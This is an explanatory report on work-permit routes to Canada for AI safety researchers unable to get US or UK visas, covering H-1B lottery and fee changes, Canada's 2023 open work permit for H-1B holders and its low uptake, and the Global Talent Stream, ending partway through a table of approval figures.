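# Canada, Switzerland and the EU as destinations for AI researchers who cannot get US or UK visas

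## Who looks beyond the US and UK, and what a work permit decides

AI safety research is technical or policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. It ranges from experiments on how models behave to proposals for how governments should regulate the companies that build them. Many of the field's employers, funders and researchers are concentrated in a few hubs, the two main ones being the San Francisco Bay Area and London.

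A researcher who is a citizen of neither the US nor the UK usually needs permission to work in either country. Researchers who want to work in the US or UK but cannot get or keep this permission are visa-blocked. Their main alternatives are Canada, the EU member states and Switzerland. All of these have immigration routes for skilled workers or scientists in general, and a safety researcher has to qualify under whichever route fits best.

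### What a permit decides

A work permit's most important term is usually which employers it allows. An employer-specific permit is valid only for the employer named on it, while an open work permit lets the holder work for almost any employer in the country. The difference matters a good deal to people who rely on short grants, fellowships and jobs at small organizations that may close when their funding ends. On an employer-specific permit, they need a new application for each move, and if their employer closes, they usually lose the right to work.

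A government may require a labour market test before issuing an employer-specific permit, to check whether a foreign hire would harm or displace local workers. The employer typically has to advertise the job, offer the going local wage and show that no suitable local candidate applied. Canada's version is the Labour Market Impact Assessment (LMIA). A research post designed around one person's ideas is hard to put through this test, so researchers need to know which routes skip it.

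Permanent residence is the right to live and work in a country without a time-limited work permit. Americans call it a green card, and the British call it settlement. A permanent resident can quit a job, join a two-person start-up or live on a grant without permission from immigration authorities. A work permit that leads to permanent residence can therefore be much more valuable than an otherwise identical one that doesn't.

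### How researchers become blocked

The simplest reason a researcher cannot get a US or UK visa is that they have no employer able to sponsor them. A sponsor files the application and takes on legal duties towards the government. Some researchers have no employer. Others have one that could legally sponsor them but has no money for lawyers and fees, or has never sponsored anyone before.

The H-1B, the main US temporary visa for skilled workers, has an annual cap. *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), a proposed rule from the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how the cap works. Congress allows 65,000 new H-1B workers a year, plus 20,000 who hold a US master's degree or higher. Universities, nonprofit research organizations and government research organizations are exempt. Other employers must register each worker first, and the government holds a lottery if there are too many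 registrations. Financial Express' *H-1B registrations tumble 38% in FY27* reports that employers submitted about 211,600 registrations for fiscal year 2027, or about five for every two places.

The draw used to be random, but since 2026 it has favoured high pay. A job at the lowest of four wage levels gets one entry and a job at the highest gets four, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. A safety organization that pays less than the big AI companies may therefore give its candidate worse odds as well as a smaller salary. An immigration lawyer quoted by SHRM, the American association of human-resources managers, says that anyone not selected in March 2026 must wait for the draw of March 2027.

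In September 2025 President Trump barred new H-1B workers from entering the US unless their employer had paid US$100,000, though the Secretary of Homeland Security can grant exceptions (*Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, Federal Register, 2025). Filing fees had previously been $2,000 to $5,000 (Davies and Mochernak, *California schools back off from hiring foreign teachers over visa fee uncertainty*, 2026). The payment does not apply to renewals, or to foreign students already in the US who move to an H-1B (*Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee*, The Indian Express). Trump has extended the requirement to September 2027, but federal courts in Massachusetts (June 2026) and California (September 2026) blocked the agencies from enforcing it, and the government has appealed both rulings. At the end of November 2026 employers did not have to pay, but DHS intends to collect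 the money if it wins (*Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee*, National Law Review).

A blocked fee can still put employers off. Long Beach, one of the Californian school districts Davies and Mochernak asked about their plans, said it would not recruit abroad while the fee was in flux because it could not absorb the cost if the fee came back. School districts hire teachers rather than AI researchers, but a small nonprofit would have the same trouble with a possible six-figure bill. Employers who went ahead without paying the fee also faced delays. A law firm cited in Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump's $100,000 fee* said some petitions took longer than the 15 business days allowed under the government's paid fast track before approvals began.

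People who already have the visa may also have to leave. An H-1B worker whose job ends generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, switch to another status or leave the country. There may also be fewer sponsors to turn to. *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee requirement for another year* (Caldwell, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump ordered officials to consider an employer's recent or planned layoffs of US workers when deciding on its H-1B petitions. An AI company that has just cut staff could therefore find it harder to hire someone another company has let go.

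The last way of getting stuck is a long wait for a green card. H-1B status generally runs for six years, and workers far enough along in the green-card process can extend it beyond that. For people born in India, the process can take more than a decade because US law limits how many employment-based green cards go to people born in any one country. People born in India accounted for 71 percent of approved H-1B petitions in fiscal 2024, according to The Indian Express. While they wait, they may have legal status and good pay but still be unable to leave a large company for independent safety work. Most employer-sponsored applicants must also get through a labour market test called PERM, and in the autumn of 2026 the Labor Department suspended eight companies from it, including Microsoft, according to Financial Express' *$100K H-1B visa fee battle escalates as Trump administration fights court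 rejection*.

The barrier to the UK's main work visa, the Skilled Worker visa, is sponsorship. The visa has no lottery, and the UK dropped its labour market test in 2020. The employer must hold a licence from the Home Office, the interior ministry, and assign the worker a certificate for one particular job. The job must meet a skill level and a salary threshold. The government raised both in July 2025, setting the general salary threshold at £41,700. A worker who wants to change employers needs a new certificate and a new application, and if the job ends, the Home Office normally cuts the remaining stay to 60 days. Sponsorship is routine for a large AI company or a university, but for a charity with five staff, the licence, charges and record-keeping may be reason enough to hire someone who already has the right to work. The main alternative that doesn't need an employer's sponsorship is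 the Global Talent visa, for which most applicants need an approved body to endorse them as a leader or potential leader in their field.

### Three invented researchers

How much this matters depends on who is applying, so this report compares the routes using three invented people. If one of them has an employer, that employer is in the country under discussion.

**A is an engineer with a job offer from a small safety nonprofit.** If the US government accepts the employer as a nonprofit research organization, A skips the cap and the lottery. If it mainly does advocacy or training, A probably has to enter the lottery.

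A cap-subject employer may soon face a second fee. In August 2026 DHS proposed charging $103,265 for every petition under the cap, on top of the $100,000 fee where both apply. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that nonprofit status alone would not exempt an employer. DHS calculated the fee by dividing about $8.8 billion in government-wide immigration costs by 85,000 petitions. It argues that employers can afford the fee because median pay for approved H-1B workers in fiscal 2025 was $133,000, or $798,000 over six years. The fee would be about 13 percent of that six-year total. But the employer would owe all of it at filing, before A started work, and a nonprofit with funding for only the next eighteen months can't realistically spread a cost over six years. Davies and Mochernak say the fee could take effect in March 2027 at the earliest.

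A nonprofit with a close academic partner has a partial workaround. According to the law firm Duane Morris, a worker can qualify for the exemption by spending at least half of their working time on duties at a university or other exempt research body. A's employer can't copy Microsoft, which opened a development centre in Vancouver in 2007 because it had trouble getting H-1B visas, as Wahba (2025) recounts in *One big winner of Trump's H1-B crackdown could be Canada*.

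**B has just finished a PhD and has a postdoctoral offer from a university.** B is in the best position of the three. American universities are exempt from the cap, and Brown University's *DHS Proposed Rule* (2026) says that the proposed $103,265 fee would not apply to them either. However, the proclamation that requires the $100,000 payment contains no general exception for universities. If the government wins its appeals, a university would owe that payment if B is living in Delhi, but normally not if B is already in Boston on a student visa. British universities generally hold sponsor licences. B is more likely to have trouble when the postdoc ends, since these contracts often last only a year or two and the next employer may be like A's.

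**C is an independent researcher who lives on a grant and has no employer.** A funder that only sends money is not an employer and won't file a petition, so C can't get an ordinary H-1B or a Skilled Worker visa, however good C's work is. C could still apply for visas for people of proven distinction, such as the US "O" visa and the UK's Global Talent visa. These suit people with a long public record, which someone two years into independent research often doesn't have. Wahba describes many of the American alternatives to the H-1B as just as hard to get, or harder. C needs an open work permit, permanent residence, or an institution willing to become an employer or host.

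### Five counts

Governments and journalists describe the success of a migration scheme with at least five different numbers, and often slide from one to another.

| Count | Who is in it |
| --- | --- |
| Eligible | Everyone who meets the conditions, including people who have never heard of the scheme |
| Applied | Those who filed an application, or whose employer did |
| Approved | Those to whom the government said yes |
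| Arrived | Those who came to the country and took up the permit |
| Stayed | Those still living there after some stated period |

The numbers tend to get smaller further down the table, and they are also published later, so early announcements usually include only the larger ones. For example, Canada's 2023 open work permit for H-1B holders reached its limit of 10,000 applications within 48 hours, but only 1,625 of those applicants had come to Canada by December 2024, according to Osman (2025), in *Canada makes another run at luring top tech talent from the U.S*.

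Only the "arrived" and "stayed" figures show that a route moved anyone. People can be eligible without doing anything. Applying is often a form of insurance, and a worker who fears losing a US visa may get approval elsewhere but never use it. People who arrive have changed country, though perhaps only briefly, so the "stayed" figure is needed to distinguish relocations from short stays. Even these two figures can overstate a scheme's effect, because some of the people counted would have come anyway on a different permit, and some totals include spouses and children along with the workers.

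H-1B registrations fell from 343,981 for fiscal 2026 to about 211,600 for fiscal 2027, but the drop does not measure how many skilled workers are looking for another country, because employers file the registrations. Some of the missing candidates are probably still in the US on another status, and others never left home. Caldwell reports a White House claim that registrations from the largest IT staffing and outsourcing firms fell by 92 percent, which suggests that much of the drop came from companies that have little to do with AI research.

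No official immigration series identifies safety researchers. Governments sort workers by occupation, employer, nationality and permit type. An engineer who tests models for dangerous behaviour is recorded as a software developer, an academic who studies AI safety as a university researcher, and someone who drafts AI legislation may be recorded as a policy analyst. The field is too small to be visible in the totals for any of those categories. If Canada issues more permits to software developers, the number going to safety researchers could therefore have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

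The remaining evidence concerns individual organizations and people. It includes where a safety organization has registered and where its staff live, who has taken a post in Zurich or Montreal, and what reasons they have given. It favours well-known people, because a professor's move is more likely to make the news than a junior engineer's. It also rarely shows why people work where they do. A staff page may show that someone works in Toronto, but usually not whether they failed to get an American visa, never wanted one, or grew up in Toronto.

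## Canada's 2023 open work permit for H-1B holders

On 27 June 2023 the Canadian government announced a Tech Talent Strategy, four measures to help Canadian businesses recruit skilled technical workers. One was an open work permit for people already living in the United States on an H-1B. The permit lasted up to three years and did not require a job offer in Canada, and spouses and dependent children could come too. Applications opened on 16 July, with a limit of 10,000 H-1B holders, not counting family members. The Migration Policy Institute's *Canada's New Tech Talent Strategy Takes Aim at High-Skilled Immigrants*, written before the opening, described the 10,000 places as a year's supply. Applications reached the limit by the end of 17 July.

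### Who could apply

The two main conditions were that applicants held valid H-1B status and lived in the US when they applied, according to *Open work permits for H-1B visa holders and their family members*, staff instructions from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC). People on holiday abroad still counted as living in the US, but people who had not yet entered the country on their H-1B visa did not. Family members also had to live in the US, and each had to submit a separate, full application. The work permit fee was C$155, plus C$85 for fingerprints and a photograph.

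Applicants faced no further test of occupation, salary or education. Canada relied on the screening that US employers and officials had already done, and Berkowitz (2024), in *Canada attempts to entice H-1B workers from US*, describes the aim as capitalizing on "US-vetted STEM talent". This kept the scheme simple but excluded anyone who had lost the US lottery. The scheme could help safety researchers who were struggling to keep a US visa, but not those who had never had one. People who couldn't get a British visa were eligible only if they held an H-1B.

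**A**, the engineer with an offer from a small safety nonprofit, would have qualified only if A was already in the US on an H-1B, perhaps at a large AI company. The permit would then have suited A very well, because the Canadian nonprofit could have hired A without a labour market test, and A could have taken another job on the same permit if the nonprofit ran out of money.

**B** has just finished a PhD. If B studied in the US, it was probably on a student visa, which did not qualify. A postdoc a year or two further on might have qualified, because the permit covered any H-1B in a specialty occupation, including those that universities sponsor outside the annual cap.

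**C**, the independent researcher living on a grant, needs an open work permit more than the other two but could not have got this one, because C has no employer and therefore no H-1B. However, an engineer on an H-1B who wanted to leave a company and do safety research on a grant, as C does, could have moved to Canada and tried it for up to three years.

Researchers could benefit only if they heard about the permit before it filled up. Anushka Gupta, a Microsoft engineer in Seattle, told Berkowitz that she would have been eligible but learned of it too late. The application portal also caused trouble. In September 2023 the government adopted a second policy, described in IRCC's *New temporary public policy to facilitate processing of some H-1B open work* (2024). It let IRCC process a small number of applications that had arrived just as the cap filled, and it gave family members another 12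 months to apply. It did not open the permit to new H-1B holders.

### From 10,000 applications to 1,625 arrivals

The official figures for applications and approvals come from IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a briefing note for the parliamentary immigration committee. The arrivals figure comes from department data that Osman reported two years later.

| Count | Figure | Who is in it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eligible | No official figure | H-1B holders living in the US |
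| Applied | 10,000 within two days | H-1B holders only |
| Applied | About 14,200 by 30 September 2023 | H-1B holders and family members |
| Approved | About 6,100 by 30 September 2023 | H-1B holders and family members |
| Arrived | 1,625 from August 2023 to December 2024 | People who came on the permit, possibly including family |
| Stayed | No official figure | |

Hundreds of thousands of people were probably eligible, given the annual US cap of 85,000 new H-1B visas and stays of up to six years. A small fraction of them was therefore enough to fill Canada's cap on applications.

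The 1,625 arrivals equal about 16 percent of the 10,000 places. The share of approved H-1B holders who came would be a better measure, but the approvals figure allows only a rough estimate because it includes families and stops eleven weeks after the opening. If about 10,000 of the 14,200 applications came from H-1B holders and approvals split the same way, IRCC had approved some 4,300 of them by the end of September. If it approved nobody else after that, and all 1,625 arrivals were H-1B holders, 38 percent of those approved came. If it approved all 10,000, the share was 16 percent. IRCC was still processing applications at the end of September, so the true share was probably well under 38 percent. Even at 38 percent, most of those approved had not moved by the end of 2024.

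The arrivals figure leaves out anyone who came in 2025 and anyone who took an ordinary Canadian work permit instead. It may also include people who did not stay in Canada. According to EY's *Canada's new Tech Talent Strategy*, border officers issued the permit when applicants entered the country, so someone could presumably have collected one on a short trip and returned to a job in the US.

This two-step process also explains a mistake in some early press coverage. Newsio's *The U.S. has lost thousands of tech workers to Canada* reported that more than 6,000 H-1B holders "had arrived" by October 2023 and attributed the figure to the Canadian government. The number is close to IRCC's count of approvals, which included family members. An approval only allowed a person to travel to Canada and collect a permit. More than 6,000 people cannot have arrived by October 2023 if arrivals through December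 2024 totaled 1,625.

These permits also can't be used to identify AI researchers, because IRCC told officers to record the occupation and employer as "Open", the province as "Unknown" and the occupation code as 99999. About 65 percent of H-1B holders worked in tech in 2023, according to Osman. If the same was true of those who came to Canada, about 1,050 tech workers arrived over 17 months. AI safety is a tiny part of the tech workforce, so the number of safety researchers among them was probably very small, and possibly zero.

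### Why so few came

The most likely explanation is that many applicants wanted a fallback. Microsoft and Amazon had announced 28,000 job cuts between them around January 2023, and laid-off H-1B workers faced the 60-day deadline. They could get permission to move to Canada for C$240 in fees and use it if they found no new sponsor in time. Shivastuti Koul, whom Microsoft had laid off, told Newsio that her main reason for applying was "to have a sense of security". Frederick Anokye, who had lost his job at the chipmaker Micron, was still looking for work in the US and planned to try Canada if he found nothing.

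Immigration lawyers gave similar accounts. Andres Pelenur, a Toronto lawyer, told Osman that people in the US "are very keen to stay in the U.S. and get their green cards". The long queue for green cards probably made people want a fallback, but it also made those who had already waited years reluctant to leave before their card arrived. Sergio Karas, another Toronto lawyer, had predicted in Berkowitz in January 2024 that holders would treat the permit as an insurance option and find a way back to the US. He made this prediction before the arrivals figure came out, so it is a bit more persuasive than an explanation after the fact. Still, the evidence consists of a few interviews and lawyers' impressions, and nobody seems to have surveyed the 10,000 applicants.

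A second problem was that approved applicants still had to find a job. Two Canadian companies that wanted foreign specialists, the quantum computing firm Xanadu and the nuclear fusion firm General Fusion, told Berkowitz that they had not dealt with any permit recipients months after the scheme filled up. This was largely because the government had set up no way for applicants and employers to find each other.

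Under Canada's Economic Mobility Pathways Pilot, by contrast, charities matched skilled refugees living abroad with Canadian employers before they travelled. In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Citizenship and Immigration's *Evidence* (2026), Carol McQueen, an IRCC official, put the placement rate at almost 100 percent. Refugees needed a job offer to take part, so a high rate is unsurprising, and the pilot had brought only about 1,300 people, including families, since 2019. The H-1B permit's great attraction was that it required no employer, but this probably also made it easy to leave unused. The lack of a job would have mattered less to a researcher with a portable grant.

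Lower Canadian pay probably put people off as well. Karas said pay and chances of advancement were better in the US.

Uncertainty about permanent residence is a weaker explanation for the early no-shows. Permit holders still had to qualify for it through Canada's ordinary programmes. Michel Laberge, General Fusion's chief science officer, thought three years was short and would have preferred to hire people permanently from the start. Moving2Canada (2026), an immigration advice site, reported in July 2026 that Canada had not held a draw reserved for science and technology workers in more than two years under Express Entry, its points system for skilled applicants. That gap began in 2024, so it can't explain why people did not move in 2023, though it may have discouraged some who were still deciding. These workers could also still get invitations through other Express Entry draws.

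### When the permits run out

The first holders arrived in August 2023, so the first full-length permits ran out in August 2026. Someone who arrived in December 2024 could have a permit until December 2027. IRCC does not extend these permits past three years. People who received shorter permits, typically because their passport was close to expiry, can apply for the rest of the three years, according to IRCC's *Open work permit extensions*. Under the staff instructions, that option closes on 16 December 2026.

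Holders who want to keep working after that need permanent residence or a different permit. An engineer at a large company may only have to do some paperwork, since the employer can support an application for an employer-specific permit. It is a much bigger problem for someone living on a grant, who came to Canada because the permit did not require an employer.

There is no public count of how many holders have become permanent residents, switched permits or left. None of the immigration measures of autumn 2026 is specific to them. The federal budget of 5 November 2026 offered up to 200,000 temporary residents a chance of permanent residence by the end of 2027, according to Global News' *Canada's new immigration level plan revealed in Budget 2026* (2026). According to MLT Aikins' *Federal Government Announces Its 2027–2029 Immigration Levels Plan* (2026), the plan's new time-limited measure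 has one group for workers, whom IRCC will work with the provinces to help according to regional labour needs, and another for people with humanitarian claims. IRCC's *Minister Metlege Diab highlights how Canada is working with provinces and territories* (2026) refers only to "select groups" already in Canada. Some H-1B permit holders may fit one of these groups. Those with higher pay may also benefit from the extra Express Entry points for high-wage work that Baxter (2026) describes in *Ottawa adding new express entry points for immigrants in 'high-wage' jobs*.

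### The successor promised in 2025

After President Trump imposed the US$100,000 H-1B fee in September 2025, Prime Minister Mark Carney promised a "clear offering" to workers whose US visas might not be renewed. Rodrigues (2025) reported in *Canada to launch accelerated pathway for H-1B holders* that the budget of 4 November 2025 announced an accelerated pathway to attract H-1B holders in healthcare, research, advanced industries and other sectors. The budget gave no details. According to Osman, immigration officials told journalists that they were still designing the programme and hoped to learn from the 2023 one.

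A month later, IRCC's *CIMM* (2025), a parliamentary briefing note on attracting talent, said the department would "develop and launch" the pathway in the coming months. It also said the wider talent strategy would not raise the total number of temporary and permanent residents, so any places for H-1B holders would have to come out of existing targets. Neither this note nor the budget briefing of the same date specified whether the pathway would lead to a work permit or straight to permanent residence.

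Some press reports made the plan look more definite than it was. Nairametrics' *Canada cuts temporary immigration, opens residency path for H-1B visa holders* (2025) described a new stream for up to 33,000 H-1B holders and other skilled professionals. The budget briefing, IRCC's *CIMM* (2025), lists the 33,000 places under a separate measure to speed up permanent residence for people on Canadian work permits. That measure was also narrower than many had expected. When details appeared in April 2026, it only sped up applications already made through provincial and regional programmes, according to Moving2Canada, so a researcher still working in the US could not use it.

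In June 2026 Alexis Graham, the acting head of IRCC's economic programmes, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Citizenship and Immigration that her department was analysing options for H-1B holders but that "no decisions on further actions have been made to date". She added that people in the most common H-1B occupations could already get fast work permits fairly easily through the Global Skills Strategy and the Global Talent Stream, and that officials were promoting these in the US. In July Moving2Canada speculated that Ottawa might be holding the pathway back while trade relations with Washington were bad.

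The November 2026 budget does not seem to have revived the idea, as neither Global News nor MLT Aikins mentions an H-1B pathway in its summary of the new immigration plan. By early December 2026, thirteen months after the promise, the government had not announced an opening date, eligibility rules or an application process, and the 2023 permit remained closed to new H-1B holders.

The government may now think the existing fast permits are enough. They work reasonably well for A, who has a Canadian employer, but do nothing for C, whom the 2023 permit did not help either. They also leave out H-1B workers who want to reach Canada before looking for a job, the group for whom the 2023 permit offered something new.

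### Should there be a special programme at all?

The Council of Canadian Innovators welcomed the 2025 announcement, as did Build Canada, a group of technology leaders that had pitched the idea that September. Build Canada argued that the measure would bring in global talent and help Canada withstand US firms' attempts to poach Canadians, according to Osman. Christian Weedbrook, Xanadu's chief executive, told Berkowitz that slowness was the main problem in hiring from abroad, and he hoped a scheme like the 2023 permit would cut delays and paperwork. He had been a postdoc in the US on an H-1B before he moved to Canada and became a citizen.

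Mikal Skuterud, an economist at the University of Waterloo, objects to special programmes in general. He argues that a simpler system would rank all candidates on one list and take the best, which would bring in strong H-1B holders without a separate programme. He told Osman that the current approach creates "a massive amount of uncertainty for people that's totally unnecessary".

Events since 2023 support his point about uncertainty. The first programme opened less than three weeks after its announcement and filled in two days, and the second has kept people waiting for more than a year. A researcher could not sensibly have planned around either. But a ranked list would not replace everything the 2023 permit did. Canada uses such a list to choose permanent residents, and a laid-off worker with 60 days left in the US may need a quick temporary permit first. Safety researchers' chances would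 also depend on the ranking criteria. If salary counts heavily, an engineer at a bank could easily outrank someone doing unusual research at a small nonprofit.

Canada also faces a political objection to recruiting abroad at all while young Canadians are struggling to find work. At the same parliamentary hearing in June 2026, the Conservative MP Costas Menegakis described a graduate of a competitive university programme who had made 500 applications and ended up working outside his field for barely more than the minimum wage. Menegakis was attacking the government's international advertising campaign for talent, but his complaint would also apply to the H-1B pathway.

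The main failure of 2023 was that most people with permission to come did not use it, and neither a higher cap nor a better ranking would fix that. Karas advised making sure that recipients came promptly and tracking whether they found jobs and stayed. Pelenur wanted the next version to include a way for people to settle permanently. Both suggestions would make the permit less useful as insurance, so a programme built on them would probably attract fewer applications than the first, even if it brought more people to Canada.

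## Canada's Global Talent Stream and the workers it draws from the US

The fast work permits that Canadian officials now recommend to H-1B holders all require a Canadian employer to start the process. They date from June 2017, when the government launched the Global Skills Strategy after growing companies complained that permits for foreign specialists took months. Under the strategy, IRCC tries to decide some skilled workers' applications within two weeks. Most of these workers' employers don't need an LMIA, Canada's labour market test. The Global Talent Stream is for technical workers whose employers do need one.

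The Global Talent Stream has no minimum recruitment requirement, according to the Government of Canada's *Program requirements for the Global Talent Stream*. In other LMIA streams, an employer has to advertise the job for between two and eight weeks before applying. Under the Global Talent Stream, the employer only has to describe any attempt to hire Canadians or permanent residents, or explain why it made none. This makes it much easier to fill research posts designed around one person's ideas.

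### Category A and Category B

Employment and Social Development Canada (ESDC), the federal employment department, runs the stream in two categories.

| | Category A | Category B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meant for | Innovative companies hiring one or two people with rare skills | Employers filling a job on a fixed list of occupations |
| Referral | Required, with a separate form for each worker | Not required |
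| Minimum pay | C$80,000 a year for the first two positions in a calendar year, C$150,000 for any more, or the prevailing wage if higher | Prevailing wage, with floors of C$80,000 to C$86,000 for a few technician and media jobs |
| Main promise | Create jobs for Canadians and permanent residents | Invest in their skills and training |

A Category A worker needs advanced knowledge of the industry, plus an advanced degree or at least five years of specialized experience. The company must operate in Canada, focus on innovation and be able to grow. A designated referral partner must confirm that the worker and the company meet these requirements. The partners include the Business Development Bank of Canada, the National Research Council's industrial research programme, the Toronto innovation centre MaRS and many regional development agencies.

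Category B needs no referral because the government has already decided that the listed occupations are short of workers. The list includes software engineers, software developers, computer engineers, data scientists, cybersecurity specialists, and mathematicians and statisticians other than actuaries. If a job is on the list, ESDC processes the application under Category B even if the company has a referral.

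Most technical safety jobs probably fit on this list. An engineer who builds tests for dangerous model behaviour counts as a software engineer, and a researcher who analyses a model's internal workings might pass as a data scientist or a mathematician. The employer suggests an occupation code and ESDC checks it. The list has no policy analysts or legal researchers, so an institute that wanted to hire someone to draft AI legislation would need a Category A referral, and would have to persuade a business-development agency that the hire would help the institute scale up.

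The government has said it will make the stream easier for AI workers to use. On 4 June 2026, it announced a fast-track pathway for them as part of AI for All, its national AI strategy. Mondaq's *Employer Options For Streamlined Immigration Paths For AI Professionals* noted at the time that the government had not specified whether the pathway would use the existing categories or a new one. The strategy also commits the government to aligning permanent residence measures so that these workers stay, according to Mondaq's *AI For All*. By late October 2026, the published requirements still had no AI category, and the occupation list dated from December 2022.

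### What the employer pays and promises

Under either category, the employer must pay at least the prevailing wage. This is the regional median for the occupation on Job Bank, the government's jobs website, or what the employer already pays similar staff, whichever is higher. Only guaranteed pay counts, so an employer can't make up for a low salary with bonuses.

The median wage changes every year. Gowling WLG's *Employer Alert* (2026) reports that the government published new figures on 18 November 2026, and employers have until 1 January to raise the pay of any foreign worker now earning less than the median. A nonprofit that budgets for exactly the median at the start of a three-year grant will therefore probably run short of money.

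The employer must also agree on a Labour Market Benefits Plan with ESDC. The plan contains the main promise for its category and at least two other benefits, each with a measurable target. ESDC reviews progress every year. If an employer makes no reasonable effort to keep its promises, ESDC will probably refuse its applications to the stream for two years. The promises remain in force if the worker becomes a permanent resident while still in the job.

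The promises can be modest. The Government of Canada's *Applicant guide for the Global Talent Stream* gives examples such as paid internships, conference travel and having the foreign worker mentor Canadian colleagues.

The application fee is C$1,000 per position. The employer can't pass it on to the worker and doesn't get it back after a refusal. Even with legal fees, the total is far less than the six-figure fee proposed for H-1B petitions under the cap, and the stream has no lottery.

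### How long it takes

ESDC aims to decide applications within 10 business days, and IRCC then aims to decide on the worker's permit within another 10. Both departments expect to meet these targets 80 percent of the time, according to the Government of Canada's *Hire a top foreign talent through the Global Talent Stream*. If both meet their targets, the process takes about four weeks.

ESDC seems to process its part of the application on time. In April 2026 it took an average of 8 business days to decide Global Talent Stream applications, compared with 64 for the ordinary high-wage stream, according to the Government of Canada's *Labour Market Impact Assessment application processing times*. The gap has probably widened since then, as Mondaq's *Increasing LMIA Processing Times Are Undermining Work Permit Extensions* puts the high-wage stream at 90 business days, or about 18 weeks, in August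 2026. A policy researcher whose job fits neither Global Talent Stream category would have to wait that long after the employer finished advertising the job.

There is less recent evidence on the permit stage. In 2018 a senior official told a parliamentary committee that the government was meeting its two-week promise more than 90 percent of the time. Nairametrics' *Canada visitor visa processing time for Nigerians rises to 103 days* (2026) reports that IRCC's general processing times for October 2026 were six weeks for applicants in the US and 11 weeks for those in India. These figures don't cover the fast track, but they show how long an applicant who misses it can expect to wait.

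Applicants can miss out on fast processing by answering one question on the online form incorrectly. They must answer yes when asked whether the employer's labour market impact assessment (LMIA) came through the Global Talent Stream, according to the Government of Canada's *Global Skills Strategy for workers*. They must also apply from outside Canada, according to the government's *How to get faster processing*.

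The second condition matters a lot to people in short-lived jobs. A researcher who moves to Canada on this route and changes employers a year later would be applying from inside the country, where general processing took about 15 weeks in October 2026. The new employer's LMIA might still take only two weeks, but the permit could take months. The stream's official instructions still mention a 2020 policy that lets some workers already in Canada start a new job before IRCC makes its final decision, so the wait may not always mean months without pay.

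### What A's nonprofit would have to do

Suppose the small safety nonprofit that wants to hire **A**, the engineer, is in Toronto and has funding for eighteen months. It can probably use Category B, since ESDC's definition of an employer covers organizations as well as businesses, and the application form asks for annual revenue "or funding". It would then go through these steps:

1. Match the job to a listed occupation, probably software engineer, and offer at least the prevailing wage for Toronto.
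2. Collect documents showing that the organization and the job are genuine. If it hasn't employed a temporary foreign worker in the past six years, it must also show that it has made reasonable efforts to keep the workplace free of abuse.
3. Draft the Benefits Plan. It could promise a paid internship for a Canadian student as its training commitment, have A supervise a junior colleague, and hire one more Canadian part-time.
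4. Apply online, up to six months before the job starts, and pay the C$1,000. Someone with authority to negotiate the plan has to be reachable, because ESDC will probably miss its 10-day target if nobody answers its questions.
5. Send A the approval letter and a signed contract. A then applies for the permit from abroad, within six months.
6. Pay for A's emergency health insurance until provincial cover begins, review A's wage every year and keep the paperwork for six years.

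These requirements are not especially hard to meet, although they would be noticeable work for a charity with five staff. They also vary somewhat by province. In British Columbia, Manitoba, Saskatchewan and Nova Scotia, the employer generally has to register with the province before it applies. In Quebec, which includes the AI hub of Montreal, the employer must apply to the federal and provincial governments at the same time, and the worker also needs a Quebec Acceptance Certificate.

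The employer can ask for up to three years, but the period has to match its real needs. A nonprofit with eighteen months of funding might reasonably ask for eighteen months.

A researcher who loses an H-1B job in the US could still use the stream, since its four weeks of processing fit within the usual 60-day grace period. But the researcher would need to find a Canadian employer almost immediately, and the employer would need to have its documents and plan mostly ready.

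The main drawback is that A's permit is tied to one employer, so if the nonprofit closed, a new employer would have to repeat the whole process. Permanent residence would solve this. In early 2025, Toronto immigration lawyer Henry Chang told The Logic, a Canadian business news site, that tech workers already in Canada typically qualify within a couple of years without their employer's backing. He was describing how the system had worked in the past, and the government was already cutting admissions when he spoke.

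### Why C does not qualify, and who can skip the test

**C**, the independent researcher living on a grant, can't use the stream because C's funder doesn't count as an employer. ESDC requires an employment relationship in which the employer directs the work, pays wages and can dismiss the worker. It also bars employers from treating a foreign worker as an independent contractor.

A charity couldn't fix this by putting C on its payroll in name only, because ESDC looks at who decides where, when and how the work is done. Staffing agencies that recruit for other businesses don't count as employers either. The charity would have to employ C full-time and manage C's work. C would then be in A's position and would lose some of the independence that made the grant attractive.

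**B**, who has just finished a PhD and has a postdoctoral offer, probably doesn't need the stream. Canada exempts postdoctoral fellows from the LMIA, and its two-week target for processing permits also covers many exempt professional jobs. B's university would give B an offer number, an exemption code and proof that it had paid a compliance fee. Researchers who join a project at a public university can work for up to 120 days without a permit. Another LMIA exemption lets large companies transfer staff with specialized knowledge from a foreign office to a Canadian one.

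Canada also has an Innovation Stream, open only to fast-growing companies that the government has selected for its Global Hypergrowth Project. This pilot skips the LMIA and offers permits of up to five years, according to IRCC's *Innovation Stream pilot*, but the permits are employer-specific. IRCC's *Program delivery update* (2026) extended the pilot to 22 March 2028. Rodrigues (2026), in *Canada extends pilot granting LMIA-exempt work permits*, counts eight participating companies. They include a customer-service chatbot developer, a legal software company, an ultrasound manufacturer and a crop-protection business, according to Oparada's *Canada Unveils 8 Companies Eligible to Sponsor Foreign Workers*. Some hire AI specialists, but none is an AI safety organization.

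### How many people have come from the US

*Canada's tech sector never actually got a Trump bump* (Hemmadi, 2025) analysed IRCC figures for the whole Global Skills Strategy from June 2017 to September 2024. IRCC approved permits for 158,415 people, of whom 38,074 lived in the US. Only 2,181 of those US residents were US citizens. The other 35,893, about 23 percent of everyone approved, were foreigners.

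These are skilled workers of all kinds, and most of them probably didn't use the Global Talent Stream. In the strategy's first 16 months, IRCC approved 21,775 people, including university professors and doctors as well as engineers (Hemmadi, 2018, *Canada's new skilled foreign-worker program is bringing in thousands of immigrants*). Over roughly the same period, ESDC approved only 3,100 positions under the Global Talent Stream, about one for every seven people IRCC approved.

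Many of those leaving the US were probably Indian. In the first 16 months, IRCC approved 11,898 Indian citizens but only 6,568 residents of India, so thousands of Indians were moving to Canada from countries other than India.

During President Trump's first term, journalists and business leaders predicted that his immigration policies would send tech workers to Canada. Hemmadi compared the number of non-citizens who came from the US then with the number who came under President Biden. The periods differ slightly in length, so monthly rates are a fairer comparison.

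| Period | Months | US residents approved, excluding US citizens | Per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2017 to December 2020 | 43 | 17,076 | 397 |
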